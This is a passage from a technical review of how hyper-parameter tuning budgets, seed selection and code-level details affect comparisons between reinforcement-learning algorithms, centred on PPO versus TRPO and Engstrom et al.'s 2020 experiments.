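Other studies run a separate search for every comparison. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) reports 21 searches, one for each combination of three tasks and seven experiments, with 20 completed trials in each. The results depended heavily on the settings and the seed, so the best of 20 trials may have won partly by luck. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), a study of control problems, also ran a search for each combination of algorithm and task. PPO's learning rate could go up to 0.001 on all three tasks, while SAC's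 could go up to 0.003 on the quadrotor (a small drone). Separate ranges are sensible if they reflect what each algorithm needs, but as with TRPO and PPO, they also affect which algorithm looks more robust.

*Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) has the most careful of these recent protocols. It gave each method a similar number of tuning runs, with a coarser grid for methods that had several hyper-parameters to tune. It tuned with four seeds on two tasks in each group of five, then reported results from 12 new seeds on all five tasks. New seeds remove most of the luck that inflated the Kindred scores. The final results include the two tuning tasks, so the protocol only partly tests whether tuned settings transfer to other tasks.

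*Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses one tuning protocol for all methods in simulation and keeps the chosen settings fixed across its locomotion tasks. For a real robot, it retunes PPO over five learning rates and four minibatch counts.

By contrast, *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), which compares the two algorithms on a simulated two-armed space robot, relies on manual tuning and lists the lack of a systematic search with equal budgets as a limitation. It uses five seeds per algorithm and careful statistics, but these describe the variation between runs of the chosen settings. They can't show whether more tuning would have changed the winner, and the effect of tuning on the comparison grows with the difference in tuning budgets.

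Settings also change between simulation and hardware. *ACCRUE* (2026) describes a method that refines a pretrained robot policy while penalizing actions that stray too far from that policy's. The penalty weight is 0.1 in simulation and 10 on the physical robot, where contact with objects makes large deviations riskier. A comparison on the robot that used the simulation value would test the method with a penalty a hundred times too weak.

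Automated tools have started to do this tuning. For *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (2026), a robot policy trained on human demonstrations, a program called AutoResearch chose a learning rate from training runs of 1,000 steps, then fixed it and chose a batch size. The final runs lasted up to 30,000 steps. This saves a lot of time, but it shares the weakness of changing one setting at a time, and short runs favour settings that learn quickly at the start.

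In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) raise a more basic objection to the usual way of tuning. A search restarts the task for every configuration and keeps only the runs of the best one. An agent that has to learn while it does a real job can't do this, because every bad run has real consequences. The Kindred search on UR-Reacher-2 alone used 120 runs of three hours each, or 360 hours of robot time. Few users could spend that long on every new task, so they would have to start from settings that worked elsewhere. For them, the relevant score for TRPO on the motor is the −20.5 it earned with the arm's settings, not the −15.1 from a full search.

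## How the winner depends on the tuning budget

A paper usually reports an algorithm's score with the best configuration the experimenter tried. Trying more configurations can only raise that score, so it depends on the tuning budget as well as on the algorithm, and the budget can decide which of two algorithms wins.

### The expected best of k tries

Suppose an experimenter runs several random configurations once each and reports the highest return. If returns across configurations follow a bell curve, the highest is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two configurations, 1.16 with five and 2.04 with 30. Each extra configuration raises the reported return more for an algorithm whose returns vary more. An algorithm with a lower average but a wider spread may therefore lose when both algorithms get one configuration and win when both get many.

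When a study publishes all its results, there is no need to assume a bell curve. Sort the $n$ returns from highest to lowest, $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(n)}$. The expected best of $k$ returns drawn without replacement is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The return $x_{(i)}$ is the best of the $k$ when the draw includes it and takes the other $k-1$ from the $n-i$ returns below it. The fraction is the number of such draws divided by the number of all possible draws. With returns of 10, 6 and 2 and $k=2$, the three possible pairs have best values of 10, 10 and 6, so the expected best is 8.67. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this formula is right on average when the configurations are independent random draws.

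Mahmood and colleagues published tables of the returns of all 30 configurations of each algorithm on two robot tasks, with one run per configuration. The figures below are calculated from those tables and do not appear in the paper.

| Configurations tried | UR-Reacher-2 (arm): TRPO | UR-Reacher-2 (arm): PPO | DXL-Reacher (motor): TRPO | DXL-Reacher (motor): PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 42.5 | −21.4 | −27.8 |
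| 2 | 88.4 | 92.3 | −18.7 | −24.4 |
| 5 | 121.1 | 133.6 | −16.6 | −21.0 |
| 10 | 137.8 | 151.3 | −15.7 | −19.5 |
| 30 | 158.6 | 176.6 | −15.1 | −17.5 |

On the arm, TRPO leads by 8 points with one try, but PPO leads from two tries on because its scores vary more across configurations (a standard deviation of 86 points, against 66 for TRPO). PPO's lead at two tries is only 4 points, and the best of two random tries varies by tens of points, so a single comparison at that budget could easily favor either algorithm.

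On the motor task, TRPO has a higher best return and a higher median than PPO at every budget. PPO gains more from tuning, which narrows the gap from 6.4 to 2.4, but it still trails after 30 tries. The winner therefore changes with the budget only on the arm task.

TRPO's lead with a single try on the arm also depends on the search ranges. If we keep only the configurations whose step size is within a factor of ten of the usual default, PPO has 19 configurations with an average return of 88, and TRPO has 23 with an average of 54. PPO then leads from the first try.

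Thirty results are a small sample for this kind of estimate. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, simulated searches of 15 to 30 trials for two text classifiers. The formula above led to the worse classifier being chosen more often than two alternatives that are biased low but less noisy. The alternative they recommend, which draws with replacement, also puts PPO ahead on the arm returns, by 90.7 to 87.1 at two tries and by 165 to 150 at 30 tries, so the change of winner does not depend on the choice of formula.

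### Luck in the best score

The highest return in a search is partly luck, as Lynnerup and colleagues' reruns on the arm showed. The standard deviation between runs in those reruns, about 33 points for PPO and 14 for TRPO, gives an upper estimate of how much luck inflates the highest return. If all 30 configurations of each algorithm were equally good and varied this much, the best of 30 single runs would on average score about 67 points above the true average for PPO and about 29 points above it for TRPO. PPO would then appear to win by about 38 points even if the two algorithms were equally good.

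Real configurations differ in quality, so the actual bias is smaller. But in the reruns, the gap between the two winners shrank from 18 points to about 1, so luck probably accounts for most of PPO's lead in the bottom row of the table.

The remedy is to rerun the chosen configuration on fresh seeds and report only those runs. Their average is an unbiased estimate of how well that configuration performs. This average may be lower than the performance of the best configuration in the search, because a noisy search can pick the wrong one. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that no unbiased estimator exists for the average of the truly best option. This matters little in practice, because a user gets the configuration that the search picked.

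Eimer and colleagues measured how much worse scores get on new seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, a swing-up task, with a budget of ten full training runs, then trained the winning configuration on ten new seeds. Their tuners included random search and DEHB, which gives many configurations short runs, continues only the promising ones and builds new configurations from the good ones. The scores below are costs, so lower is better, and an episode that never reaches the goal costs 500.

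| Tuner | Seeds per configuration | Cost during tuning | Cost on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 10 | 108 | 100 |
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |

They attribute the gaps to overfitting, meaning the search chose configurations that happened to suit the tuning seeds. That is plausible for random search, where the gap disappeared with ten seeds per configuration. But overfitting can't explain the last row. If a run has a cost of about 80 when it learns the task and 500 when it fails, an average of 465 means that about one run in twelve learned it. Such a configuration has about a one in 250,000 chance of succeeding on all five tuning seeds. Something besides the seeds probably differed between the tuning runs and the test runs.

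Eimer and colleagues point out that comparing a new method's score on its tuning seeds with a baseline's score on fresh seeds is unfair. At the time, few papers reported their tuning seeds. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple fix. It adds 100,000 to every seed number in its tuning runs, which have 200 trials per search, so tuning and evaluation never share a seed.

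Tuning with few seeds also makes the final ranking less stable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose hyper-parameters on two of six tasks and then evaluated them on all six with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied more between experiments that used three seeds for tuning than between those that used 100.

Selecting the best seed after training has the same bias as selecting the best configuration. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned more from each environment step, while PPO, which ran many simulations in parallel, often reached competitive scores in less wall-clock time. However, the two kinds of plot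 are not directly comparable, because the plots against time highlight the best of six runs and the plots against environment steps show the average. Taking the best of six adds about 1.27 standard deviations. The time plots also show all six runs faintly, so readers can check, and PPO's speed advantage is in principle large enough to remain if the average were used instead.

### Spending the budget well

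The result also depends on how the experimenter uses the tuning budget. Grid search wastes most of its runs when only some settings matter. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tests three values of it, three times each, while nine random configurations test nine different values.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, tested this idea on small neural networks that classified images of handwritten digits and simple shapes. They drew 256 random configurations for each of eight data sets and compared them with an earlier study's grid searches, which averaged 100 trials per data set. With seven hyper-parameters to tune, the best of eight random trials matched or beat the grid. When they added image-preprocessing options to the search, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently. With 64 trials,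 it found better networks than it had without those options.

They then fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate how much each setting mattered. Only one to four of the seven settings mattered on each data set. The learning rate mattered on all eight data sets, but which other settings mattered varied, so no single small grid would have suited them all. Random search did less well against an expert's careful mix of manual and grid search. On deep belief networks, which had 32 settings, it equalled that mix on four of seven data sets, did better on one and did worse on the other two.

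If good configurations fill a fraction $v$ of the search range, the chance that $T$ random tries include at least one is $1-(1-v)^T$. It takes 59 tries to have a 95% chance of finding a configuration in the best 5%. The 30 tries per algorithm in the robot study gave a 79% chance of doing so. This calculation ignores noise. A reinforcement-learning search may well include a good configuration but fail to recognise it because a worse one had a luckier seed.

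Random search ignores the results of earlier tries. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* introduced two methods that use those results to choose the next configuration, and found better networks with them than with random search. One of these methods is a common choice in the tuning program Optuna. The expected-best formula does not apply to these searches, because their tries are not independent.

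Eimer and colleagues tested whether automated tuners help in reinforcement learning. In their small experiments, ten full runs were often enough to match or beat the best single run from sweeps of 125 runs, though those scores came from the seeds used for tuning. They then compared the tuners with published, hand-tuned settings on three robot tasks from the Brax simulator and three Procgen games. The Procgen baseline was IDAAC, a relative of PPO whose settings had taken 810 runs to find. They gave each tuner up to 16 or 64 runs, repeated each search three times and tested the winning settings on ten unseen seeds.

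With 64 runs, DEHB had an average rank of 1.0 on both Brax and Procgen, against 1.3 for the hand-tuned settings (lower is better). With 16 runs it still ranked ahead of them, at 1.3 against 1.7 on Brax and 1.7 against 2 on Procgen. Random search with 64 runs ranked 3.3 on Brax and 3 on Procgen, partly because its choices on Brax overfitted to the tuning seeds. Ranks over three tasks are a coarse measure, but the result undermines the common excuse that tuning baselines takes too much compute.

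An automated search is limited by the ranges it is given. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of methods that learn from recorded data, checks whether the ranges are too narrow. It compares how often trials have any setting within 5% of the edge of its range, in the best tenth of trials and in the whole search. If the best trials cluster at the edge, better values probably lie outside the range.

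### Reporting performance at every budget

A paper can plot the expected best score against the number of configurations tried, instead of reporting one number. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for natural language processing. The curve needs no new experiments, because the results of one random search include those of many smaller ones.

One experiment compared logistic regression (a simple classifier) with a convolutional neural network on a task that sorts film reviews into five grades, running 50 random hyper-parameter trials for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below ten trials, and the network was better above that. After 50 trials, the best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. The usual report would include only those two numbers and recommend the network.

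The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in trials or computing time. A run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, so 50 trials took 25 times as much computing time for the network. In another experiment, Dodge and colleagues measured the budget in time and compared three ways of representing words. One did best for budgets under 2 hours, another between about 6 hours and a day, and a third at 10 days. A published recommendation for the second held only in the middle of that range.

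Budget curves are now also used in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data. An experimenter can easily train many policies this way, but has to run them on the real task to find out which is best. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, recalculated published results on a version of the Hopper task. The best return was 2,179 for behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, and 2,832 for CQL, a more elaborate method. But the original study had tried 3 configurations of behavioural cloning and 30 of CQL. With three tries, CQL's expected best return was 2,072, slightly below behavioural cloning, and CQL took the lead somewhere between four and eight tries. Two other methods, CRR and BREMEN, also swapped places in that range.

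If each policy's score is noisy, the best score on such a curve is still partly luck. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, remove that luck by simulating the whole tuning process. They train 20 policies with random configurations from a fixed range and run each policy for many episodes, so that its true average return is known. Each simulation then uses eight of these policies and a limited number of test episodes. An algorithm chooses which policy to test next, favouring those that look good or have had few tests. The score at each budget is the true average return of the policy that looks best so far, averaged over 500 simulations. Jackson and colleagues also count the search range as part of the method, so researchers can't choose a different range for each task without saying so.

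Two papers have used this protocol on tasks where an agent learns to reach goals from recorded data. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the new method and its main rival ranked in the same order up to 200 test episodes on six data sets, so a ranking doesn't always depend on the budget. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method reached 80% success after 35 test episodes and 84% after 200.

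The budget in this protocol counts test episodes but not training. That makes sense for recorded data, but TRPO and PPO collect their own experience, so every extra configuration requires a full training run. The number of runs is the more useful unit for them.

### Tuned methods against default baselines

Most researchers spend months tuning their own method and much less time tuning the methods they compare it with. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this the "designer's curse" and illustrates it on the Lunar Lander task. An algorithm made up for the example appears far better than DQN, a standard method that learns $Q$ values. But the DQN results come from free code whose default settings suited another task. DQN does much better when retuned for Lunar Lander, so the first comparison was misleading.

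On the robot arm, PPO with ten tries has an expected best return of 151, against 51 for TRPO with one. With the budgets reversed, TRPO gets 138 and PPO gets 43. Either algorithm can therefore win by about 100 points, while the gap with ten tries each is 14. A default configuration is usually better than a random one, so leaving a baseline at its defaults should have a smaller effect than in these examples, unless the defaults come from a very different task.

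Dodge and colleagues found an imbalance of this kind in the paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The paper reported that its new model, DGEM, beat three others, but did not say how any of them had been tuned. Dodge and colleagues ran their own random searches and estimated that, on average, DGEM needed about 20 trials to reach its published score, while the simplest baseline, which counts overlapping words, needed about 2. With a larger budget, every model clearly beat its published score, and the top model changed with the budget. The estimates depend on the search ranges, which Dodge and colleagues had to guess, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by the ranges alone.

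Readers usually can't check whether the tuning budget affected which algorithm won. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyper-parameter settings, but only 10% reported the number of tuning trials and 8% the search ranges.

Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method the same tuning budget and search procedure. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) does this for algorithms that learn to attack simulated computer networks, with 250 Optuna trials each. The search stops a trial after its second evaluation if it is doing worse than the median of earlier trials, which saves time but disadvantages algorithms that learn slowly at first.

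A comparison can be unfair even if every algorithm gets the same number of tuning trials. With six trials, an algorithm with one hyper-parameter can be tested at six values, while an algorithm with two might be tested at only three values of one and two of the other. Years of experience have also narrowed the sensible ranges for popular methods, and a trial of one method may take far more compute than a trial of another. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests giving the baselines a small advantage.

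Dodge and colleagues note that a comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still support a conclusion when the method with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning would only increase its lead. On the motor task, for example, TRPO has an expected best return of −16.6 with five tries, better than PPO's −17.5 with all 30. More tries for TRPO would not change that result, though different search ranges for PPO might.

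## TRPO against PPO with the code details equalised: Engstrom et al. 2020

Even with equal tuning budgets, a comparison is unfair if one implementation contains improvements that the other lacks. Schulman and colleagues reported that PPO outperformed other policy gradient methods, and many researchers credited its clipped objective. But the PPO code in OpenAI Baselines also contained nine additions that the TRPO baseline lacked, which the PPO paper barely described or left out. Engstrom and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without these additions to see how much of PPO's lead came from the clipped objective.

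### The nine additions

| Addition | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | limits how far the value network's predictions move in one update |
| Reward scaling | divides each reward by a running standard deviation |
| Orthogonal initialization | sets the starting weights by a special scheme, with a different scale for each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | lowers the learning rate during training |
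| Reward clipping | cuts rewards off at a fixed limit, usually ±5 or ±10 |
| Observation normalization | rescales each input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 |
| Observation clipping | cuts inputs off at a limit, usually ±10 |
| Tanh units | puts tanh functions between the layers of both networks |
| Gradient clipping | shrinks the gradient whenever its total length exceeds 0.5 |

None of these depends on PPO's clipped objective, so TRPO can use them with little or no adaptation. Engstrom and colleagues had only enough computing power to test the first four separately.

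Value clipping extends PPO's clipping from the policy to the value network. The code computes the squared error of the new prediction with and without limiting that prediction to within $\epsilon$ of the old one, and trains on the larger error. Suppose the old prediction was 10, the target is 12 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 10.2, the limited version stays at 10.2 and its error of 3.24 is the larger one, so this state stops contributing a gradient. The prediction can move only about 0.2 per update, however far away the target is. Whether this limit is tight or loose depends on the size of the rewards, so value clipping interacts with reward scaling.

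For reward scaling, the code keeps a running discounted sum of rewards, $R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+r_t$, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of the sum's values so far. If a task's rewards were ten times larger, the standard deviation would be too, so the value network would train on about the same numbers.

Orthogonal initialization starts each layer with weight vectors at right angles to one another. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang et al., ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide based on rebuilding the official code, lists the scales as √2 for the hidden layers, 1 for the value network's output layer and 0.01 for the policy's output layer. The 0.01 scale makes the untrained policy centre its torques near zero in every state. Annealing lowers the learning rate linearly, from 0.0003 to 0 on the robot tasks.

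Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO with all 16 on-off combinations of these four details on Walker2d and Humanoid. For each combination they tried a grid of learning rates with five seeds and kept the rate with the best average return. For each detail, they then compared the final returns of the 80 agents on each task with the detail on and off. Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each changed the returns considerably, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest return within the grid. They found no evidence that value clipping helped. They used the same seeds to choose the learning rates and to compare the returns, so the returns are slightly too high, but this affects all 16 combinations in the same way.

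Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average return on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, but that multiplying every reward by a constant worked just as well. They suspect that scaling helps by bringing the rewards to the same scale as the value network's initial predictions. PPO therefore has a reward multiplier that matters much as DDPG's does, and the official code sets it automatically. A TRPO baseline without reward scaling learns from the task's unscaled rewards.

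### Two step rules, with and without the details

The main experiment compares four variants. PPO includes the code details as implemented in Baselines, and PPO-M ("minimal") omits them. TRPO is the plain algorithm, and TRPO+ adds the details. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each variant by grid search, then trained at least 80 agents for each table entry. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| Variant | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
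|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 [3,157, 3,426] | 2,513 [2,391, 2,632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO-M | 2,735 [2,602, 2,866] | 2,142 [2,008, 2,279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO | 2,791 [2,709, 2,873] | 2,043 [1,948, 2,136] | 586 [576, 596] |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 [2,976, 3,126] | 2,466 [2,381, 2,549] | 1,030 [979, 1,083] |

Subtracting one entry from another gives the effect of the code details under each step rule, and the effect of the step rule with and without those details.

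| Change | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the details to PPO-M | +557 | +371 | +132 |
| Add the details to TRPO | +259 | +423 | +444 |
| Replace TRPO's step with PPO's, no details | −56 | +99 | +88 |
| Replace TRPO's step with PPO's, with details | +242 | +47 | −224 |

The code details raise the return in all six cases, and none of the six pairs of intervals overlap. PPO's step rule gives a higher return than TRPO's in four cases and a lower one in two. On Humanoid, PPO's rule gives a higher return than TRPO's when neither algorithm uses the details, but a much lower one when both do.

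Standard PPO beats plain TRPO, the comparison most papers made, by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Adding the code details to TRPO raises its score by 52% of that lead on Walker2d, 90% on Hopper and 202% on Humanoid, where TRPO+ overtakes PPO. Removing them from PPO lowers its score by 111%, 79% and 60% of the lead, respectively. The two sets of percentages differ because the details help one step rule more than the other. In every case, though, the details account for at least half of the lead, which supports the paper's claim that they explain most of it.

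The paper's names for its two summary measures, "average algorithmic improvement" and "average code-level improvement", are misleading because both are maxima. The first is the larger of the two step-rule effects, ignoring sign, and the second is the larger of the two effects of the code details.

| Measure | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step rule, as published (maximum) | 242 | 99 | 224 |
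| Details, as published (maximum) | 557 | 421 | 444 |
| Step rule, true average | 149 | 73 | 156 |
| Details, true average | 408 | 397 | 288 |

With true averages, the code details have 1.8 to 5.4 times the effect of the step rule. The published measures give 2.0 to 4.3 times, so the mislabelling doesn't change the conclusion.

Engstrom et al. also make a stronger claim, that the choice between PPO and TRPO does not seem to matter significantly once the details are fixed. This is harder to defend, because the intervals don't overlap in three of the six comparisons (Walker2d with the details, and Humanoid with and without them). A gap of 224 points on Humanoid is larger than the 132 points that PPO gained from all the details together.

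The Humanoid returns are also very low. The task gives 5 points for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. A return of 806 means the robot fell after roughly 160 steps, and 1,030 means roughly 200. The Humanoid column therefore compares variants early in learning, and the order might change with longer training.

### Who got more tuning?

The four searches differed in scope. For PPO, Engstrom and colleagues kept the code details from Baselines fixed and searched over the value network's learning rate, the clipping threshold and the learning-rate schedule. For TRPO+ they also searched over the details themselves, and added a schedule that lets the KL limit change during training. The details could therefore be tuned to each task for TRPO+, an option PPO did not have. The appendix lists what each search covered but not how many configurations it tried.

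In the final settings for Humanoid, TRPO+ used $\lambda$ = 0.85, while PPO, PPO-M and TRPO all used 0.95. The lower $\lambda$, which is not one of the nine details, shortens the effective horizon of the advantage estimates from about 17 steps to about 6. TRPO+ also had a higher KL limit than TRPO (0.1 against 0.07) and one-sixth of its value-network learning rate. TRPO+ scored 444 points more than TRPO on Humanoid, its largest gain on any task, and some of that gain probably comes from these different settings. PPO might have gained from a lower $\lambda$ too.

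The conclusion also holds without TRPO+. PPO and PPO-M had similar hyper-parameter searches, as did PPO-M and TRPO. The code details add 557, 371 and 132 points between PPO-M and PPO, while the step rule changes the score by −56, 99 and 88 points between TRPO and PPO-M. The details matter more on every task, though only modestly more on Humanoid.

PPO may also have benefited from earlier tuning that no grid search captures. The developers of Baselines chose its code details while working on PPO, and they published benchmark scores for Walker2d and Hopper. If they adjusted the details to raise those scores, PPO-M lacks settings that were tuned for PPO, and years of similar tuning for TRPO might have produced better settings than those in TRPO+.

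All the variants collected 2,048 steps per update and used two hidden layers of 64 units, so the experiment doesn't show how they compare at other batch or network sizes. It also covers only three robots in one simulator. The statistics are much better than in earlier comparisons, and with 80 agents per entry, chance variation between seeds can't explain the main differences. However, the intervals don't include the uncertainty from the hyper-parameter search, and a different grid could have produced different winners.

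### PPO without clipping

If the code details matter so much, PPO might not need its clipped objective. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with PPO-NoClip, which sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{32}$ so that the clip never applies. They searched over the code details for this variant too.

| Variant | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-NoClip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
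| PPO-M | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |

The paper describes the difference between PPO and PPO-NoClip as small. It is small on Humanoid and arguably on Hopper, but on Walker2d PPO-NoClip scores 13% lower despite its extra tuning, and the intervals are well apart. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) nevertheless reports that PPO without clipping performs "indistinguishably" from the full algorithm. PPO-NoClip also beats PPO-M on all three tasks, but that comparison both removes the clipping and adds the code details, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

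The best learning rates suggest that clipping makes larger policy steps safe. The best policy learning rate for PPO was 0.0004 on Walker2d, 0.0003 on Hopper and 0.00015 on Humanoid. For PPO-NoClip it was 5 to 7.5 times smaller on each task. Without clipping, a small learning rate has to keep the policy from moving too far. This probably explains why the objective without clipping did so badly in the original PPO experiments. Schulman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every version, which suits the clipped one. A careful search over the learning rate recovers much of the benefit of clipping.

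### Clipping does not keep the ratio within its bound

Engstrom et al. also found that on Humanoid, the largest probability ratio in each batch was consistently above the limit of $1+\epsilon$ for both PPO and PPO-M. The average KL divergence stayed small for both compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07. For PPO, which includes the code details, it peaked halfway through training and then fell, as one would expect from a falling learning rate, while for PPO-M it kept rising. The details therefore changed how far the policy moved, which is what separates TRPO from PPO in theory.

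The largest ratio in a batch of 2,048 actions is a harsh test, since a single unusual action is enough to fail it. But the violations can also be large. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) trained PPO on Ant, a four-legged robot, with annealing and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the threshold that scored best. The ratios should have stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, but they ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. With more epochs per batch, they grew without bound.

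*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) explains how a ratio can keep growing after clipping takes effect. The clipped action no longer contributes a gradient, but the other actions in the batch still change the shared network weights. Those changes can push the ratio further out, and the objective has no term to bring it back.

A KL penalty does pull the policy back, because the penalty grows as the policy moves away. Hsu and colleagues built small tasks where this matters. In one, the agent chooses among 100 actions. Half give no reward, nearly all the others give about 0.5, and one gives 1. PPO with clipping settled on a mediocre action in about half of its runs, while PPO with a KL penalty found the best action in all 20. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, clipping still failed in 15% of runs. On the robot tasks, the two objectives performed about equally well when the policy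 drew its actions from a bounded distribution instead of a bell curve.

These tasks are artificial and the learning rate of 0.1 was deliberately high, but the results still weaken any general claim that the step rule hardly matters. Engstrom et al. showed that the step rule mattered less than the code details on three robots, where rewards change smoothly with the action. It may matter a great deal on tasks with many separate actions and one rare good one.

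Sun and colleagues instead removed the clipping. Their algorithm, ESPO, trains on the surrogate objective without it and stops the epochs once the ratios differ from 1 by more than a threshold on average. They report that ESPO significantly outperformed PPO across many control tasks. It replaces two hyper-parameters, the clipping threshold and the number of epochs, with one.

PPO's KL divergence can also be much larger in practice than in Engstrom and colleagues' tuned runs. Huang and colleagues found that it generally stayed below 0.02, and they treat higher values as a sign of a bug. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies several algorithms to the search for solar-cell materials. In its experiments, PPO's divergence ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, and 40 to 64% of the probability ratios were clipped. TRPO's divergence stayed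 between 0.004 and 0.009, under its limit of 0.01, so comparing the two runs also means comparing very different step sizes.

### Thirty-seven details, and which PPO is the official one

The official PPO code contains more than nine such details. Huang and colleagues list 37: 13 for all tasks, 9 for Atari games, 9 for robots with continuous actions, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions with several parts. Some are easy to miss, such as the Adam optimizer's epsilon constant, which the code sets to 0.00001. The PPO paper doesn't mention this value, and the user can't change it through the settings.

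They also traced the history of the official code and found that its scores had changed along the way.

| Version of the official PPO code | Breakout (Atari) | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, as in the PPO paper | 275 | about 2,250 | about 3,000 | about 1,750 |
| 2018 benchmarks | 114 | 2,316 | 3,425 | 1,669 |
| January 2020 | 409 | 2,449 | 3,142 | 2,149 |

The robot scores are fairly stable, though the first row used an older version of the tasks. On Breakout, the latest version scores 3.6 times as much as the 2018 one. A paper that says it used the official PPO code could have used any of these versions. Scores from other libraries differ even more, from about 1,700 to 9,664 on HalfCheetah. But the highest comes from a single run of 44 million steps, so the table can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of longer training.

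Huang and colleagues aimed to reproduce the official results and did not test the details one at a time. The survey for economists overstates their importance when it claims that omitting any of the 37 details materially changes the results. Andrychowicz and colleagues, for instance, found that one of them, rescaling the advantages within each minibatch, made little difference.

At least one detail in the official code looks like a mistake. When an episode reaches its time limit, the code sets the next state's value to zero, as if the robot had fallen, although a robot still walking could have gone on collecting rewards. Huang and colleagues agree that the code should estimate that value, but they kept the error so that their version would match the original. According to the survey, Pardo and colleagues found in 2018 that this error lowers scores by 20 to 40% on the standard robot tasks.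 If so, its effect is comparable to that of all of Engstrom and colleagues' details combined on Hopper, where they added 17% to PPO's score and 21% to TRPO's.

Details outside the algorithm can matter as much. Hundal and colleagues investigated why three good PPO libraries still differed on nine Atari games. On Atlantis, the Baselines code averaged 2,088,141 points and the other two 881,192 and 946,388. Baselines allowed longer episodes. With the same limit as the others, 108,000 frames, its average fell to 848,218, and on three of the nine games the libraries no longer differed significantly. The libraries also clipped and averaged gradients differently, but neither difference explained the gaps. The differences on the other six games remain unexplained.

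The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". Huang and colleagues conclude from the TRPO results that if the two objectives perform about equally well with the same code details, PPO is the better choice because it needs much less computation.

### Comparisons since then

Recent papers still report PPO ahead of TRPO, often without equalising the code. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), which used three seeds, TRPO trails PPO on every robot task and takes seven times as much computation. The paper attributes TRPO's weaker performance to its single policy step per batch, against ten epochs for PPO. That may well be part of the reason, but TRPO+ also takes a single step per batch, and it nearly matched PPO on Hopper and beat it on Humanoid, so the single step can't be the whole explanation.

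*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) is a fairer test on different tasks. Its agents learn to generate objects, such as DNA sequences and small molecules, with a probability that depends on their reward. Earlier work had reported better results for TRPO, but PPO did better here even though the paper gave TRPO the same advantage estimation and value training as its version of PPO. The gap was smaller on grid tasks where the agent earned more reward away from the best regions. This suggests that PPO's step rule can have an advantage of its own, at least when good solutions are hard to find.

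Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, used PPO and TRPO as baselines for a new method, BPPO, with nine seeds per task. PPO beat TRPO on eight of eleven simulated control tasks, and TRPO won on Hopper, Humanoid and a pole-balancing task. Both baselines look weak next to Engstrom and colleagues' results. On Hopper, PPO scored 618 and TRPO 913, both less than a robot gets for standing still, while plain TRPO reached 2,043 in the earlier study. On Humanoid, PPO scored 148 and TRPO 205.

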